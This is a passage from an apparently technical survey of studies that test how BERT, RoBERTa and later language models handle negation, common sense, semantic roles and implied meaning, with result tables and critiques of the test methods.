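| Less natural, affirmative | 8 | 75% | 75% |
| Less natural, negative | 8 | 0% | 0% |

On the simple sentences, both models chose the word that matched the noun's category every time, with or without "not". On the natural sentences, "not" usually reversed the choice. BERT-large got all eight negative comparisons and six of the eight affirmative ones right, so it switched words correctly in six of the eight contexts.

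These samples are very small. With eight comparisons, a single sentence changes the score by 12.5 percentage points, and a model that was right only 63% of the time in the long run could still get all eight right. The gap between 18 out of 18 and 0 out of 18 is too large to be chance, but the 18 pairs all have the same form, so they cannot establish how often BERT fails on negation in general.

For "A robin is a ___", BERT-large's top predictions were "bird", "robin", "person", "hunter" and "pigeon". For "A robin is not a ___", they were "robin", "bird", "penguin", "man" and "fly". Even on natural sentences, its top predictions often contradicted each other. After "Most smokers find that quitting is very", its two most likely words were "difficult" and "easy". "Romantic" was among its top predictions for both the affirmative and negative versions of a sentence about a fast food dinner on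 a first date.

Ettinger suspects that BERT does better on the natural statements because similar statements are more common in its training text, rather than because of naturalness itself. A model trained on many statements that quitting smoking isn't easy can complete that sentence correctly without having learned what "not" does in general.

In *Larger Probes Tell a Different Story*, Shivagunde, Lialin and Rumshisky (2023) expanded the small sample of 18 simple pairs into two larger sets, one of 770 pairs made with a template and one of 750 made with GPT-3. They measured sensitivity as the share of pairs in which adding "not" changed the model's top word. BERT-large's sensitivity was 33.3% on the original pairs, 53.5% on the template set and 40.3% on the GPT-3 set. They concluded that the small test had exaggerated the problem.

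However, this measure is much weaker than Ettinger's because it counts any change, right or wrong. In the robin example, adding "not" changed BERT-large's top word from "bird" to "robin", which counts as sensitivity but produces another false sentence. Newer generative models can also react to "not" without getting the answer right. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested six that shifted towards the right answer in over 95% of cases but got only about half of the negated prompts right.

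### Negating known facts

Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, ran a much larger test, with 42,867 negated sentences. They built these from LAMA, a collection of fill-in-the-blank questions about facts, such as "Birds can ___". Most of the questions come from templates like "X was born in ___", so they could produce thousands of negated questions by negating each template by hand.

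They compared the model's predictions for each question and its negated version in two ways. One was the share of questions for which the top word stayed the same. The other was the rank correlation between the two full lists of predictions. These are the results for BERT-large:

| Type of fact | Questions | Same top word | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 2,937 | 20.1% | 0.883 |
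| Date of birth | 1,825 | 0.3% | 0.568 |
| Place of death | 765 | 13.2% | 0.870 |
| Wikidata, one-to-one relations | 937 | 22.7% | 0.472 |
| Wikidata, many-to-one relations | 20,006 | 45.0% | 0.848 |
| Wikidata, many-to-many relations | 13,096 | 54.2% | 0.889 |
| Common sense | 2,996 | 31.3% | 0.886 |
| General questions | 305 | 41.9% | 0.865 |

BERT predicted "fly" for both "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___", and gave it a slightly higher probability in the negated version. But the two sizes of BERT generally had less overlap between their predictions for original and negated sentences than the older models in the comparison.

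The correlations are hard to interpret alone because two lists covering a whole vocabulary will agree on thousands of words that fit neither sentence. Kassner and Schütze also compared affirmative questions that shared a template but had different answers, such as where Einstein and Newton were born. For all but two types of fact, these correlations were lower than those between a question and its negation. Adding "not" usually changed BERT's predictions less than replacing the subject did.

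The overlap figures measure how little "not" changes the answer, not how often the answer is wrong. If BERT wrongly guesses that someone was born in Kiev, repeating "Kiev" after "was not born in" makes a true sentence. Low overlap can also mislead. The top word almost never stayed the same for dates of birth, but Kassner and Schütze found that many of those predictions were nonsense, probably because people rarely write "was not born in" before a year. BERT sometimes did well. For "The capital of X is not ___", it predicted plausible continuations such as "known" and "listed" instead of a city.

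A second experiment suggests that BERT relies heavily on association. Kassner and Schütze added a misleading word before questions that BERT-large had answered correctly, as in "Talk? Birds can ___", which BERT then completed with "talk". When the added word was a wrong answer to which BERT already gave a high probability, accuracy fell from 100% to between 0% and 70%, depending on the type of fact.

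Kassner and Schütze suspected that BERT handles negation badly partly because negated sentences are rare in its training text. To study this, they trained a new model with BERT-base's architecture on an artificial language with equal numbers of affirmative and negative sentences. The language had 200 subjects in ten groups and 20 adjectives in ten antonym pairs. If a group was good, then "x is good" and "x is not bad" were both true for every member x.

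The training text included every true sentence about 70% of the subjects. For each of the other subjects, it included either only the affirmative sentences or only the negative ones, and the model was tested on filling in blanks in the sentences left out. A model that had learned how "not" works could infer "x is not bad" from "x is good". Accuracy was 0.9 on sentences from training but only 0.2 on those left out, whether affirmative or negative. A shortage of negated sentences can't explain the low accuracy, since they made up half the training text.

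They then fine-tuned the model to classify sentences as true or false, where the false ones were true sentences with "not" added or removed. The model classified every test sentence correctly, so it could learn the rule from labelled examples even though it had not learned it from filling in blanks. The artificial language had only one sentence pattern, so this result doesn't show that labelled examples would work as well for ordinary English.

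### Why "A robin is not a tree" is an odd test

"A robin is a ___" has few true endings, while "A robin is not a ___" has countless ones, including "tree", "spoon" and "senator". Training a model to predict text does not push it to give any of them a high probability. This is a serious problem for tests that score only the top word. Ettinger's test mostly avoids it by comparing just two words, and she did not score the top predictions for negative sentences.

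Comparing two words is still an imperfect test, because BERT is trained to predict likely words, whether or not they make true sentences. People usually deny things that someone might have believed. Nieuwland and Kuperberg give "A whale is not a fish" as an example of a useful denial, whereas nobody needs to be told that a robin is not a tree. A quiz or a textbook may well contain the false statement "A robin is not a bird". If that statement is more common in writing than "A robin is not a tree", a perfect predictor of text would also choose "bird".

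The N400, an early brain response in humans, shows a similar pattern. Fischler and colleagues found that "tree" produced a larger N400 than "bird" after both "A robin is a" and "A robin is not a", so the response followed the association between the words rather than the truth of the sentence. Some psychologists concluded that people first process the affirmative statement and apply "not" afterwards.

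Nieuwland and Kuperberg tested another explanation, that the sentences were too strange. Their 24 participants read statements such as "With proper equipment, scuba-diving isn't very dangerous", which corrects a plausible belief, and "Bulletproof vests aren't very dangerous", which is true but pointless. False words produced a larger N400 than true ones when the denial was natural, just as in affirmative sentences, but true and false words produced similar responses when the denial was pointless. BERT shows a similar pattern on this study's sentences, scoring well on natural denials and poorly on pointless ones.

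Later studies disagree about how much naturalness explains. Haase and colleagues used pairs such as "George Clooney is not an actor" and "George Clooney is not a singer", in which the professions are related. The N400 still did not depend on whether the negative sentences were true. *Informative Use of Negation* reports an experiment in which people guessed the meanings of invented words, and the N400 was insensitive to "not" even when the negation was informative.

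Response times fit the naturalness explanation better. In *Pragmatics mitigates the cost of negation*, Souza Filho and Hafri (2025) asked 75 people to judge statements about coloured shapes. True negative statements took longer to judge than false ones when the situation gave no reason to deny anything, but the difference was not significant when the statement could correct a mistake.

The resemblance to the N400 makes BERT's errors less surprising, but the completions are still false. People soon recognise that "A robin is not a bird" is false, whereas BERT's prediction is its final output. An application that uses that prediction to state facts will state something false.

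### Adding a context

Gubelmann and Handschuh (2022), in *Context Matters*, argue that earlier tests had confused a failure to understand negation with a failure to guess the context. "Birds cannot fly" is a reasonable remark from someone looking at ostriches, and nothing in the sentence rules that context out. They therefore wrote short texts in which the first sentence settles what the second can say:

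- Jessica is a printer who doesn't like to draw. However, she does like to ___.
- Jessica is a printer who tries to draw as often as possible. So, she really does like to ___.

"Draw" is the one verb that can't fill the blank in the first text, but it fits well in the second. The answer depends only on the text, so knowledge about birds or printers doesn't change it.

The test fills its templates with 200 first names and 91 professions. It takes each verb from the model's completions of "Jessica is a printer and she likes to ___", including both likely and less likely ones. It then counts how often the model repeats the verb from the first sentence.

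Gubelmann and Handschuh's best model, a version of RoBERTa-large, repeated the verb in about 8% of negative texts and 52% of affirmative ones. Nearly all the models they tested repeated it less often after a negation, and they conclude that the best ones understand negation. But they had trained their best model further on about 315,000 Wikipedia sentences, so its result doesn't describe the standard RoBERTa-large.

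BERT's results depended strongly on the verb. The further-trained version of BERT-large repeated the forbidden verb almost 40% of the time when that verb was the model's top prediction for that person. When the verb ranked 50th or lower, the rate fell to about 2%, probably in large part because the model was unlikely to predict the verb anyway.

### The Self-Contained Negation Test

Kletz, Amsili and Candito (2024), in *The Self-Contained Negation Test Set*, repeated part of this experiment and found that negation was not the only thing affecting the results. The affirmative and negative texts also differed in other ways, such as "tries to draw as often as possible" against "doesn't like to draw". Small words in the second sentence mattered a great deal. When Kletz and colleagues removed "however" and "so" and varied only "does" and "really", the standard models repeated the verb this often:

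| Second sentence | BERT-large, affirmative | BERT-large, negative | RoBERTa-large, affirmative | RoBERTa-large, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She likes to ___ | 24.6% | 3.3% | 44.2% | 27.3% |
| She does like to ___ | 91.8% | 58.3% | 31.8% | 25.1% |
| She really likes to ___ | 99.6% | 73.6% | 94.1% | 25.3% |
| She really does like to ___ | 100% | 96.3% | 99.8% | 55.9% |

BERT-large's 3.3% in the first row is weak evidence that it handles negation well, because the model repeated the verb in only 24.6% of the matching affirmative texts. It may have avoided a verb like "draw" after a negation only because it wouldn't have used that verb in any case.

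Their own test removes this problem. It works as follows:

1. Fill in "Jessica is a dancer who likes to smoke. She is happy to ___" with many names, professions and verbs.
2. Keep only the texts for which the model's top prediction repeats the verb, here "smoke".
3. Add "not" to the first sentence, the second, or both, and change nothing else.
4. Count how often the model stops repeating the verb.

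The model repeats the verb in 100% of the starting texts by construction, so any fall must come from the edit. With one negation, repeating the verb produces a contradiction, and a good model should stop. With two, repetition is natural again: someone who doesn't like to smoke isn't happy to smoke. In another control, Kletz and colleagues added "very" instead of "not", to check whether any extra word would disturb the prediction. The table gives the share of texts in which each model stopped repeating the verb:

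| Edited text | Good result | BERT-base | BERT-large | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She doesn't like to smoke. She is happy to ___ | high | 1.2% | 16.5% | 66.9% | 82.8% |
| She likes to smoke. She isn't happy to ___ | high | 3.6% | 44.7% | 27.7% | 64.7% |
| She doesn't like to smoke. She isn't happy to ___ | low | 1.5% | 9.7% | 12.1% | 43.5% |
| She likes to smoke. She is very happy to ___ | low | 25.5% | 42.9% | 23.3% | 26.0% |

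(The first sentence in the real test names a person and a profession.)

BERT-base repeated the forbidden verb in more than 96% of the texts with one negation, and adding "very" changed its answer far more often than adding "not" did. These results are strong evidence that BERT's earlier failures did not come only from odd sentences or missing context.

BERT-large appears to do better when the negation is close to the blank, at 44.7%. But "very" in the same position had nearly the same effect, at 42.9%, so the model may just be reacting to an extra word rather than showing a partial understanding of negation.

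RoBERTa-large reacted much more to a single "not" than to "very", whichever sentence contained the negation. Kletz and colleagues consider it the only one of the four models that reasonably meets their criteria. It still predicted the forbidden verb in 17.2% of texts with the negation in the first sentence and 35.3% with the negation in the second. It also stopped repeating the verb in 43.5% of texts with two negations. Other verbs are possible in those texts, so this is not strictly an error, but it suggests that the model combines two negations less reliably than it handles one.

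Kletz and colleagues also tested whether the effect of negation depended on who the sentences were about, since one person's dislike of smoking is no evidence of whether another person likes it. They wrote new texts in which the second sentence either repeated the name from the first or used a different one, and again kept only those for which the model repeated the verb when there was no negation. Adding a negation to the first sentence made RoBERTa-large stop repeating the verb in 64.1% of texts about one person, but in only 1.9% of texts about two people of the same gender and 10.8% of texts about two people of different genders. The model was therefore doing more than avoiding any verb that followed "doesn't like to".

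RoBERTa-base performed less well when the name was repeated. It stopped using the forbidden verb in only 12.6% of texts, down from 66.9% with a pronoun. Kletz and colleagues could not tell whether the model had processed the negation incorrectly or had treated the two mentions of the name as different people.

### What a wrong completion says about a sentence vector

A wrong completion is evidence about the vector at one position, the blank. Leaving out some details of BERT's output layer, the score for a word w is

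score(w) = h · e_w

where h is the vector at the blank and e_w is a vector that the model stores for the word. "Bird" beats "tree" whenever h · (e_bird − e_tree) is positive. This depends on only one direction in a space of several hundred dimensions, whereas the cosine between two vectors depends on all of them.

A two-dimensional example shows how far apart the two tests can be. Suppose that e_bird − e_tree is (1, 0), so that only the first number decides between the words:

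| Blank after "A robin is a" | Blank after "A robin is not a" | Words chosen | Cosine between the blanks |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | (1, 5) | bird, bird | 0.20 |
| (0.1, 5) | (−0.1, 5) | bird, tree | 0.999 |

In the first row, "not" changes the vector greatly, but the completion is still wrong. In the second, the completion is right, although the vectors are almost identical. So you can't tell from the completion how close a sentence's vector is to its negation's.

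Vectors can also contain information about negation that the predictions don't use. In *Probing structural constraints of negation in Pretrained Language Models*, Kletz, Candito and Amsili (2024) trained small classifiers to detect whether a sentence contained "not" from the vector of one other token. The classifiers were right 72% to 77% of the time with BERT and RoBERTa, compared with 50% for guessing. Traces of "not" therefore spread to the vectors of other words in the sentence, and an average of the token vectors could retain them. But detecting that a sentence contains "not" is easier than working out how the negation changes its meaning.

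Sentence encoders also go through further training, which can greatly change how well they handle negation. The best encoder on SemAntoNeg and one that scored near chance both started from RoBERTa-large, so that model's ability to fill in blanks cannot explain the difference. BERT's wrong completions are better evidence of what blank-filling alone teaches. Blank-filling did not teach BERT-base, at least, to reverse a prediction after "not", so an encoder built on BERT-base would have to learn this from later training.

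## Fill-in-the-blank tests of common sense, pragmatic inference and roles

Two sentences can share nearly all their words and still differ in meaning, even when neither contains a negation. A sentence can also imply something it doesn't state. Ettinger's other two test sets cover these cases.

Common sense is everyday knowledge that writers rarely spell out, such as that people cut wood with a saw. Pragmatic inference is working out what a speaker implies but doesn't say. Someone who says "Jo ate some of the cake" usually implies that Jo didn't eat all of it. A semantic role is the part someone plays in an event. "The waitress served the customer" and "The customer served the waitress" contain the same words, but the two people swap roles.

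### CPRAG-102

CPRAG-102 tests common sense and pragmatic inference together. It has 34 two-sentence contexts with three endings each, for a total of 102 items. In one context, a man complains that he can't get the red colour off his face after a kiss. The second sentence is "He finally just asked her to stop wearing that ___". The expected ending is "lipstick". The wrong endings are "mascara", which is also makeup, and "bracelet", which is not. Any of the three fits the second sentence, so the model has to use the first, which never contains the answer.

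The contexts come from an experiment that the psychologists Federmeier and Kutas published in 1999. The expected endings had an average cloze probability of 0.74, and almost nobody chose either of the others. Ettinger gave the contexts to both sizes of BERT:

| Result | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| Expected word is the top prediction | 23.5% | 35.3% |
| Expected word is in the top five | 52.9% | 52.9% |
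| Expected word beats both wrong endings | 73.5% | 79.4% |
| It beats both by more than 0.01 in probability | 44.1% | 58.8% |

Random guessing would rank the expected word above the other two a third of the time, so both models clearly encode some of the relevant knowledge. The difference between 73.5% and 79.4% is two of the 34 contexts.

Ettinger considered a margin of 0.01 very generous, because people's preference for the right word was much larger. But BERT spreads its probability over 30,000 tokens, and many of them may fit. If it gave "lipstick" a probability of 0.009 and "mascara" 0.0001, the right word would be 90 times as likely and still miss the margin. The lower scores in the last row therefore partly reflect low confidence in any single word, not only confusion between similar words.

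Ettinger also checked whether BERT could find the answers from isolated words. In one control, she shuffled the words of the first sentence. In another, she cut the second sentence down to the two words before the blank. The table gives the share of contexts with the expected word in the top five:

| Context | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.9% | 52.9% |
| First sentence shuffled | 36.1% | 39.2% |
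| Second sentence cut short | 35.3% | 32.4% |
| Both | 22.1% | 21.3% |

BERT uses word order and the more distant words, since each change lowered its score. But with both changes, it still found the expected word in about a fifth of the contexts. Many of the contexts where it succeeded despite a change contained a word closely tied to the answer, such as "touchdown" for "football" or "checkmate" for "chess", so BERT may need little more than association to complete them.

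BERT-large did worse when no single word in the context points to the answer. In one context, Pablo wants to cut lumber for shelves and asks to borrow something from his neighbour. BERT-large's top predictions were "car", "house", "room", "truck" and "apartment". In another, a child at the zoo asks whether someone painted the black and white stripes on an animal. BERT-large predicted "cat", "person", "human", "bird" and "species", but not "zebra". In both cases, the predictions roughly fit the second sentence of the context but don't reflect what the first describes.

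### ROLE-88

ROLE-88 consists of 44 pairs of sentences with swapped roles, taken from a 2016 study by Chow and colleagues:

- The restaurant owner forgot which customer the waitress had ___
- The restaurant owner forgot which waitress the customer had ___

"Served" fits the first sentence but is odd in the second. People's cloze answers changed with the swap, but their N400 responses to the verb hardly changed.

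BERT-large had one of people's most common answers among its top five predictions for 37.5% of the sentences, and BERT-base for 27.3%. The preference test compares the same verb in the two orders:

P(served | customer … waitress had) > P(served | waitress … customer had)

BERT-large passed 86.4% of the time and BERT-base 75.0%, compared with 50% for guessing. When Ettinger required a difference of more than 0.01, the scores fell to 43.2% and 31.8%. People's preference was also weaker here than on CPRAG-102, with an average difference in cloze probability of 0.233.

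The waitress example shows how a model can pass the preference test and still complete the sentence badly. Both models ranked "served" first in both the right order and the reversed one. BERT-large still gave it a probability about 0.6 higher in the right order, so the swap had a large effect on the vector at the blank.

To see which nouns mattered, Ettinger replaced one of them with a vague word, as in "which one the waitress had". BERT-large's top-five score fell from 37.5% to 18.2% without the first noun and to 21.6% without the second, while BERT-base lost at most five points either way. The larger model apparently combined the two nouns, while the smaller one usually did about as well with only one. BERT-base offered "killed" and "bitten" both for what a bear had done to a girl and for what a girl had done to a bear. BERT-large offered "killed" only for what the bear had done.

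### Later encoders and a larger role test

Lialin, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Life after BERT*, ran the same sets on later models. Shivagunde and colleagues, who had expanded the negation set, also used GPT-3 to write a larger role test, ROLE-1500, with 750 pairs. These are top-five scores:

| Model | CPRAG-102 | ROLE-88 | ROLE-1500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 52.9% | 27.3% | 20.3% |
| BERT-large | 52.9% | 37.5% | 21.5% |
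| RoBERTa-large | 82.4% | 55.7% | 26.1% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge, version 2 | 85.3% | 50.0% | 29.0% |
| T5-xl | 58.8% | 44.3% | 21.5% |

RoBERTa-large has nearly the same design as BERT-large but was trained on ten times as much text. More text can't be the whole explanation, because T5-xl was trained on even more and did much worse on CPRAG-102. Size can't be the whole explanation either, since ALBERT-xxlarge has 235 million parameters and T5-xl has 2.8 billion.

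Some of the T5-xl answers marked wrong were plausible. Lialin and colleagues judged 79.4% of the model's CPRAG predictions plausible. For example, after a girl announces checkmate, "She was getting to be really good at ___" can end with "this" as well as "chess". Punctuation had an even larger effect, since removing the full stop that Ettinger had put after the blank lowered BERT's top-five score from 52.9% to 3%.

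Their preference scores look unreliable. RoBERTa-large supposedly ranked the expected CPRAG word above both wrong endings in only 29.4% of contexts, although it had that word in its top five in 82.4%. Both figures can be true only if a wrong ending such as "mascara" was also in the top five in most contexts. The models that split text the way BERT does all scored above 70%, and every other model scored below 33%. This gap seems more likely to come from a fault in how the test looked up words in the other models' vocabularies than from such a sharp difference in ability.

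The low scores on ROLE-1500 are also hard to interpret. Two people who completed a sample of the sentences matched the target word only 10% of the time and hardly ever agreed with each other. Many verbs fit "which journalist the celebrities had ___", so a model that misses the target verb may still have identified the roles correctly. The preference test measures roles better because it keeps the verb fixed and changes only who does what.

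### Implicature and presupposition

An implicature is something a speaker suggests without stating it. "Jo ate some of the cake" suggests that Jo didn't eat all of it, but the speaker can add "In fact, Jo ate all of it" without contradiction. A presupposition is something a sentence takes for granted. "Jo's cat yawned" presupposes that Jo has a cat, and so do "Jo's cat didn't yawn" and "Did Jo's cat yawn?" A sentence and its negation therefore share their presuppositions, which is one good reason for their embeddings to be fairly close.

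In *Are Natural Language Inference Models IMPPRESsive?*, Jeretič, Warstadt and colleagues (2020) generated more than 25,000 sentence pairs to test implicature and presupposition. They fine-tuned BERT-large on a general NLI dataset and had it label each pair rather than fill in a blank.

Whether "some" entails "not all" has two defensible answers. A strictly logical reader labels the pair neutral, because "some of the cake is gone" is also true when all of it is gone, while a reader who draws the implicature labels it an entailment. Across all the test pairs built on "some" and "all", BERT's labels matched the implicature 55% of the time, strict logic 36% of the time, and neither 9% of the time. BERT did much worse on other scales. It treated "or" and "and" as synonyms, and did the same with "good" and "excellent", which left it no basis for inferring that a film someone calls good is probably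 not excellent.

BERT recognised some presuppositions very reliably, such as that "Jo's cat yawned" presupposes Jo has a cat. It almost never recognised those involving numbers, such as that "both flowers that bloomed" means exactly two bloomed. Jeretič and colleagues also tested the models on sentences turned into questions, negations or conditionals, counting only cases where a model had first passed simpler checks. For the presuppositions it knew, BERT was right at least 80% of the time on these transformed sentences. But a simple model that added up fixed word vectors, ignoring word order, scored at least 90%. The phrase "Jo's cat" signals the presupposition wherever it appears, so a model can pass this part of the test by spotting words.

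BERT is unlikely to have learned these inferences directly from the training data. In a sample of 200 training-style pairs, at least two of three experts agreed on only eight presuppositions and three implicatures. Jeretič and colleagues suggest that BERT learned the patterns from ordinary text before fine-tuning.

### Where current models stand

By 2026, large language models matched people on the textbook cases but not on implied meaning in real conversation. Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, had models judge whether an implied belief was true. In one item, someone on the phone says "We're close to the golf course", which implies that the family golfs near home.

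| Kind of implicature | Items | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Some" implying "not all" | 46 | 100% | 100% |
| Implied causes in newspaper text | 31 | 94% | 90% |
| Short invented dialogues | 144 | 81% | 91% |
| Real telephone conversations | 50 | 60% | 78% |

The first row is weaker evidence than it looks, because two models predicted "not all" and scored 100% even without the utterance. On the telephone conversations, all but one of the leading models in the comparison scored below 50%.

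However, the expected answer was always "true", so a model that answers "true" only when the evidence is strong would do badly. The standard for people was also easier. They gave ratings from 1 to 7, and the researchers counted an item as correct if its average rating was above zero after adjusting for each person's own average.

A second test added a remark that cancelled the implicature. In 40% of cases from the telephone conversations, the best model recognised the implicature and then lowered its confidence in it, compared with 72% for people. GPT-5.4 did so in 32%. When the added remark instead supported the implicature, GPT-5.4 raised its confidence in only 32% of cases. This last figure may understate its performance, because the researchers estimated its confidence from ten sampled answers, and if all ten were already "true", the estimate could not rise.

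In *DRInQ*, Arai and Ren (2026) tested whether models can tell what a question implies. When a timid guest asks a host beside an open window "Don't you feel cold?", the guest probably wants the window closed. Each item offered five interpretations. On the 400 hardest items, OpenAI's o3 was the best model at 67%, while people scored 88%. The gap is probably smaller on ordinary questions, because Arai and Ren chose the hard items partly because models and people disagreed on them. They also kept only items on which at least four of five annotators agreed, so those annotators couldn't average below 80%. The models often erred by reading too much into a scene. When an older sibling offered to carry some heavy shopping, one model chose the interpretation "You clearly can't handle that by yourself."

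Some models also interpret conditionals differently from people. Most listeners take "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you $50" to mean that there is no money without mowing, but "If you're hungry, there's pizza in the oven" to mean that the pizza is there either way. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (Morosi, Pantelidou et al., 2026) compared 25 models with 313 people in four languages. People drew both inferences. Some models kept to strict logic, and others gave both kinds of sentence the same reading. Training a model to reason made no reliable difference. The models ranged from GPT-5 to a small relative of BERT, so the overall result doesn't describe the best models.

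On common sense, *BrainBench* (2026) reports that the best of eight leading models answered 80.3% of 100 brainteasers correctly, although people find them very easy. The brainteasers target known weaknesses of models, so the error rate on everyday questions should be lower. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested in the four studies, so the gaps may now be smaller.

### Implied meaning in sentence vectors

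As with the negation tests, none of these scores measures an embedding. A large language model can refer to the whole text while reasoning towards its answer, but an embedding model has to capture an implied meaning in a single vector before anyone asks about it.

Swapping the roles in "The waitress served the customer" leaves the average of its GloVe vectors unchanged, so the two sentences have a cosine similarity of exactly 1. BERT's token vectors depend on context and can differ between the two sentences, but averaging may remove the difference. In the multilingual test ALEE, encoders did worse on swapped roles than on added negations.

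Sun and colleagues tested implied meaning directly, alongside their work on stance. In one task, the encoder embeds a conversation and several possible implied meanings, and the closest meaning by cosine counts as its answer. In two others, a classifier trained on the embeddings labels replies to questions, first from the reply alone and then with the implied meaning written out. These are some of the results:

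| Representation | Implied meaning chosen by cosine | Reply alone | Reply with meaning written out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 24.9% | 49.2% | 52.9% |
| Tokens only, no order or context | 29.3% | 69.4% | 78.2% |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 35.4% | 72.4% | 83.1% |
| Stella | 51.1% | 79.8% | 81.9% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 56.0% | 79.4% | 84.9% |
| Linq-Mistral | 47.5% | 89.3% | 88.6% |

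If an embedding already contained what a reply implies, writing out the implication should add little. In the last two columns, doing so added almost 11 points for all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the popular encoder that got 1.9% on SemAntoNeg, and nothing for Linq-Mistral, which is built on a large language model. Yet Linq-Mistral chose the right implied meaning by cosine similarity less than half the time. As with sentiment, a classifier can find information in the vectors that has little influence on cosine, though the tasks differ too much for an exact comparison.

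The encoders' high scores on presupposition are less informative. On one of the two presupposition tasks, nine of the 14 encoders scored 85.2%. Such different models would hardly get the same score unless their classifiers gave nearly every question the same answer, probably the most common one. On the other task, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 scored 60.0%, below the 66.9% that Sun and colleagues got from the tokens alone, while Linq-Mistral reached 91.4%.

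## Negation tests for fine-tuned classifiers

Fine-tuning adapts the whole encoder to a labelled task, such as classifying film reviews as positive or negative, so the classifier's test results reflect both the encoder and the training data. If the labels in the training data rarely depend on "not", the classifier may ignore the word even though the encoder could have learned to use it.

Carranza Tejada, Scholtes and Spanakis (2021), in *A study of BERT's processing of negations to determine sentiment*, kept the encoder the same and varied the data. They took labelled tweets and film reviews and made a second version of each sentence by adding or removing a negation. After training only on sentences without negation, BERT recognised 79% of positive sentences without negation but only 28% of positive sentences with it. After training on both versions, it recognised 90% and 89%, respectively.

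The conclusion that BERT memorises cue words instead of understanding negation rests partly on a review whose predicted label changed when "is not" became "isn't". But the edited sentence had a negation in both halves, and few readers could tell whether it was praise. A classifier that has never seen a labelled example with "not" has also had little chance to learn how the word affects a label.

### CheckList

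Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, borrowed a method from software testing, in which engineers write simple cases with known answers and count the failures. Their tool, CheckList, generates cases from templates. "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}" yields "I didn't love the food" and hundreds of similar sentences, all unfavourable. CheckList has three types of test:

- A minimum functionality test uses simple cases with known answers.
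- An invariance test changes something irrelevant, such as the name of a city, and checks that the prediction stays the same.
- A directional expectation test makes a change with a known effect. Adding "You are lame" to a tweet about an airline, for example, should not make the tweet more favourable.

The negation tests are all of the minimum functionality type. Ribeiro and colleagues ran them on the base versions of BERT and RoBERTa, fine-tuned on the film reviews of SST-2, and on services sold by Microsoft, Google and Amazon in 2019. The table gives failure rates:

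| Example | Right answer | BERT | RoBERTa | Commercial services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The food is not poor | favourable or neutral | 13.2% | 2.6% | 18.8–54.2% |
| I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't | favourable or neutral | 84.8% | 7.2% | 90.4–100% |
| I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great | unfavourable | 74.0% | 30.2% | 98.4–100% |
| This aircraft is not private | neutral | 98.4% | 95.4% | 39.6–74.2% |

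On the ordinary SST-2 benchmark, BERT scored 92.7% and RoBERTa 94.8%. On the benchmark sentences that contain a negation, they scored 91.5% and 93.9%. These scores don't reveal that BERT fails when the negation comes at the end of the sentence, whereas RoBERTa mostly handles it correctly.

The last row is weak evidence about negation, because BERT also failed on 94.6% of neutral sentences without negation, and RoBERTa on 81.8%. SST-2 has no neutral label, so Ribeiro and colleagues counted a prediction as neutral if the probability of "favourable" was between one third and two thirds.

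The other failure rates describe particular constructions. Sentences from one template are nearly identical, so a thousand of them are closer to one observation than to a thousand. Some are also unlike what people usually write, such as an opinion of a pilot qualified by the day of the week. BERT's 84.8% failure rate therefore doesn't mean that it misreads most negated reviews.

Later classifiers had similar gaps. In *SYNTHEVAL*, Zhao, Köksal and colleagues (2024) tested a version of RoBERTa-large that other researchers had fine-tuned on 15 sentiment datasets. It scored 92.4% on SST-2 and got every sentence like "This book is not awful" right, but it scored 10.17% on examples like "I thought this book was awful. I was wrong." These examples contain no negation word, so learning how "not" works would not help. The low score is a poor guide to the error rate on ordinary reviews, because Zhao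 and colleagues had looked for patterns among the sentences on which the classifier and a large language model disagreed most.

### Duplicate questions

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested classifiers that decide whether two Quora questions ask the same thing. BERT scored 91.1% on the ordinary benchmark and RoBERTa 91.3%. These are their failure rates on three kinds of template:

| Pair | Same question? | BERT | RoBERTa |
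|---|---|---|---|
| How can I become a biased person? / … a person who is not biased? | no | 18.6% | 0.0% |
| How can I become a positive person? / … a person who is not negative? | yes | 81.6% | 88.6% |
| How can I become more optimistic? / … less pessimistic? | yes | 69.4% | 100.0% |

RoBERTa could get its perfect score in the first row without understanding negation, by answering "different" whenever only one of the two questions contains "not". A classifier that followed this rule would fail every pair in the second row, and RoBERTa fails most of them.

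The third row suggests another cause, because RoBERTa failed on all of those pairs even though none contains "not". It may be unable to match a word with its reversed antonym, whether "not" or another word does the reversing. Also, "not negative" doesn't mean quite the same as "positive", just as "not bad" doesn't quite mean "good", although the same advice would probably help people asking either question.

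Negation can be harder for a model to handle in a question than in a passage. Ribeiro and colleagues tested a BERT-large model fine-tuned to answer questions about a passage. It failed every question like "Who is not an actor?" about passages like "Aaron is an editor. Mark is an actor." When the negation was in the passage instead, as in "Aaron is not a writer. Rebecca is.", it failed 67.5% of the questions.

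However, classifiers don't always do worst on negation. In *Trusting RoBERTa over BERT*, Tarunesh, Aditya and Choudhury (2021) wrote 194 templates to test natural language inference (NLI). BERT-base scored 84.5% on the ordinary benchmark and 59.4% on the templates, while RoBERTa-large scored 90.2% and 68.2%. Both scored 67% on the seven negation templates, but on implicature BERT-base scored only 30% and RoBERTa-large 35%.

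### Negation in the training data

Benchmarks give so little warning of these failures partly because a classifier can usually ignore the negations in them. In *An Analysis of Natural Language Inference Benchmarks through the Lens of Negation*, Hossain, Kovatchev and colleagues (2020) counted negated sentences in three NLI collections. They found negation in 1.2% of sentences in the Stanford corpus (whose texts are photo captions), 7.2% in RTE (an older and much smaller collection) and 22.6% in MultiNLI (which covers ten genres). MultiNLI isn't short of negation, since they found it in 28% of sentences from books and 9% from Wikipedia.

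They also read 100 negated pairs from each collection and called a negation unimportant if removing it left the correct label unchanged. For example, "A man with no shirt on is performing with a baton" entails that a man is doing things with a baton, whether or not he is wearing a shirt. The negation was unimportant in 76% of the pairs from RTE, 48% from the Stanford corpus and 52% from MultiNLI.

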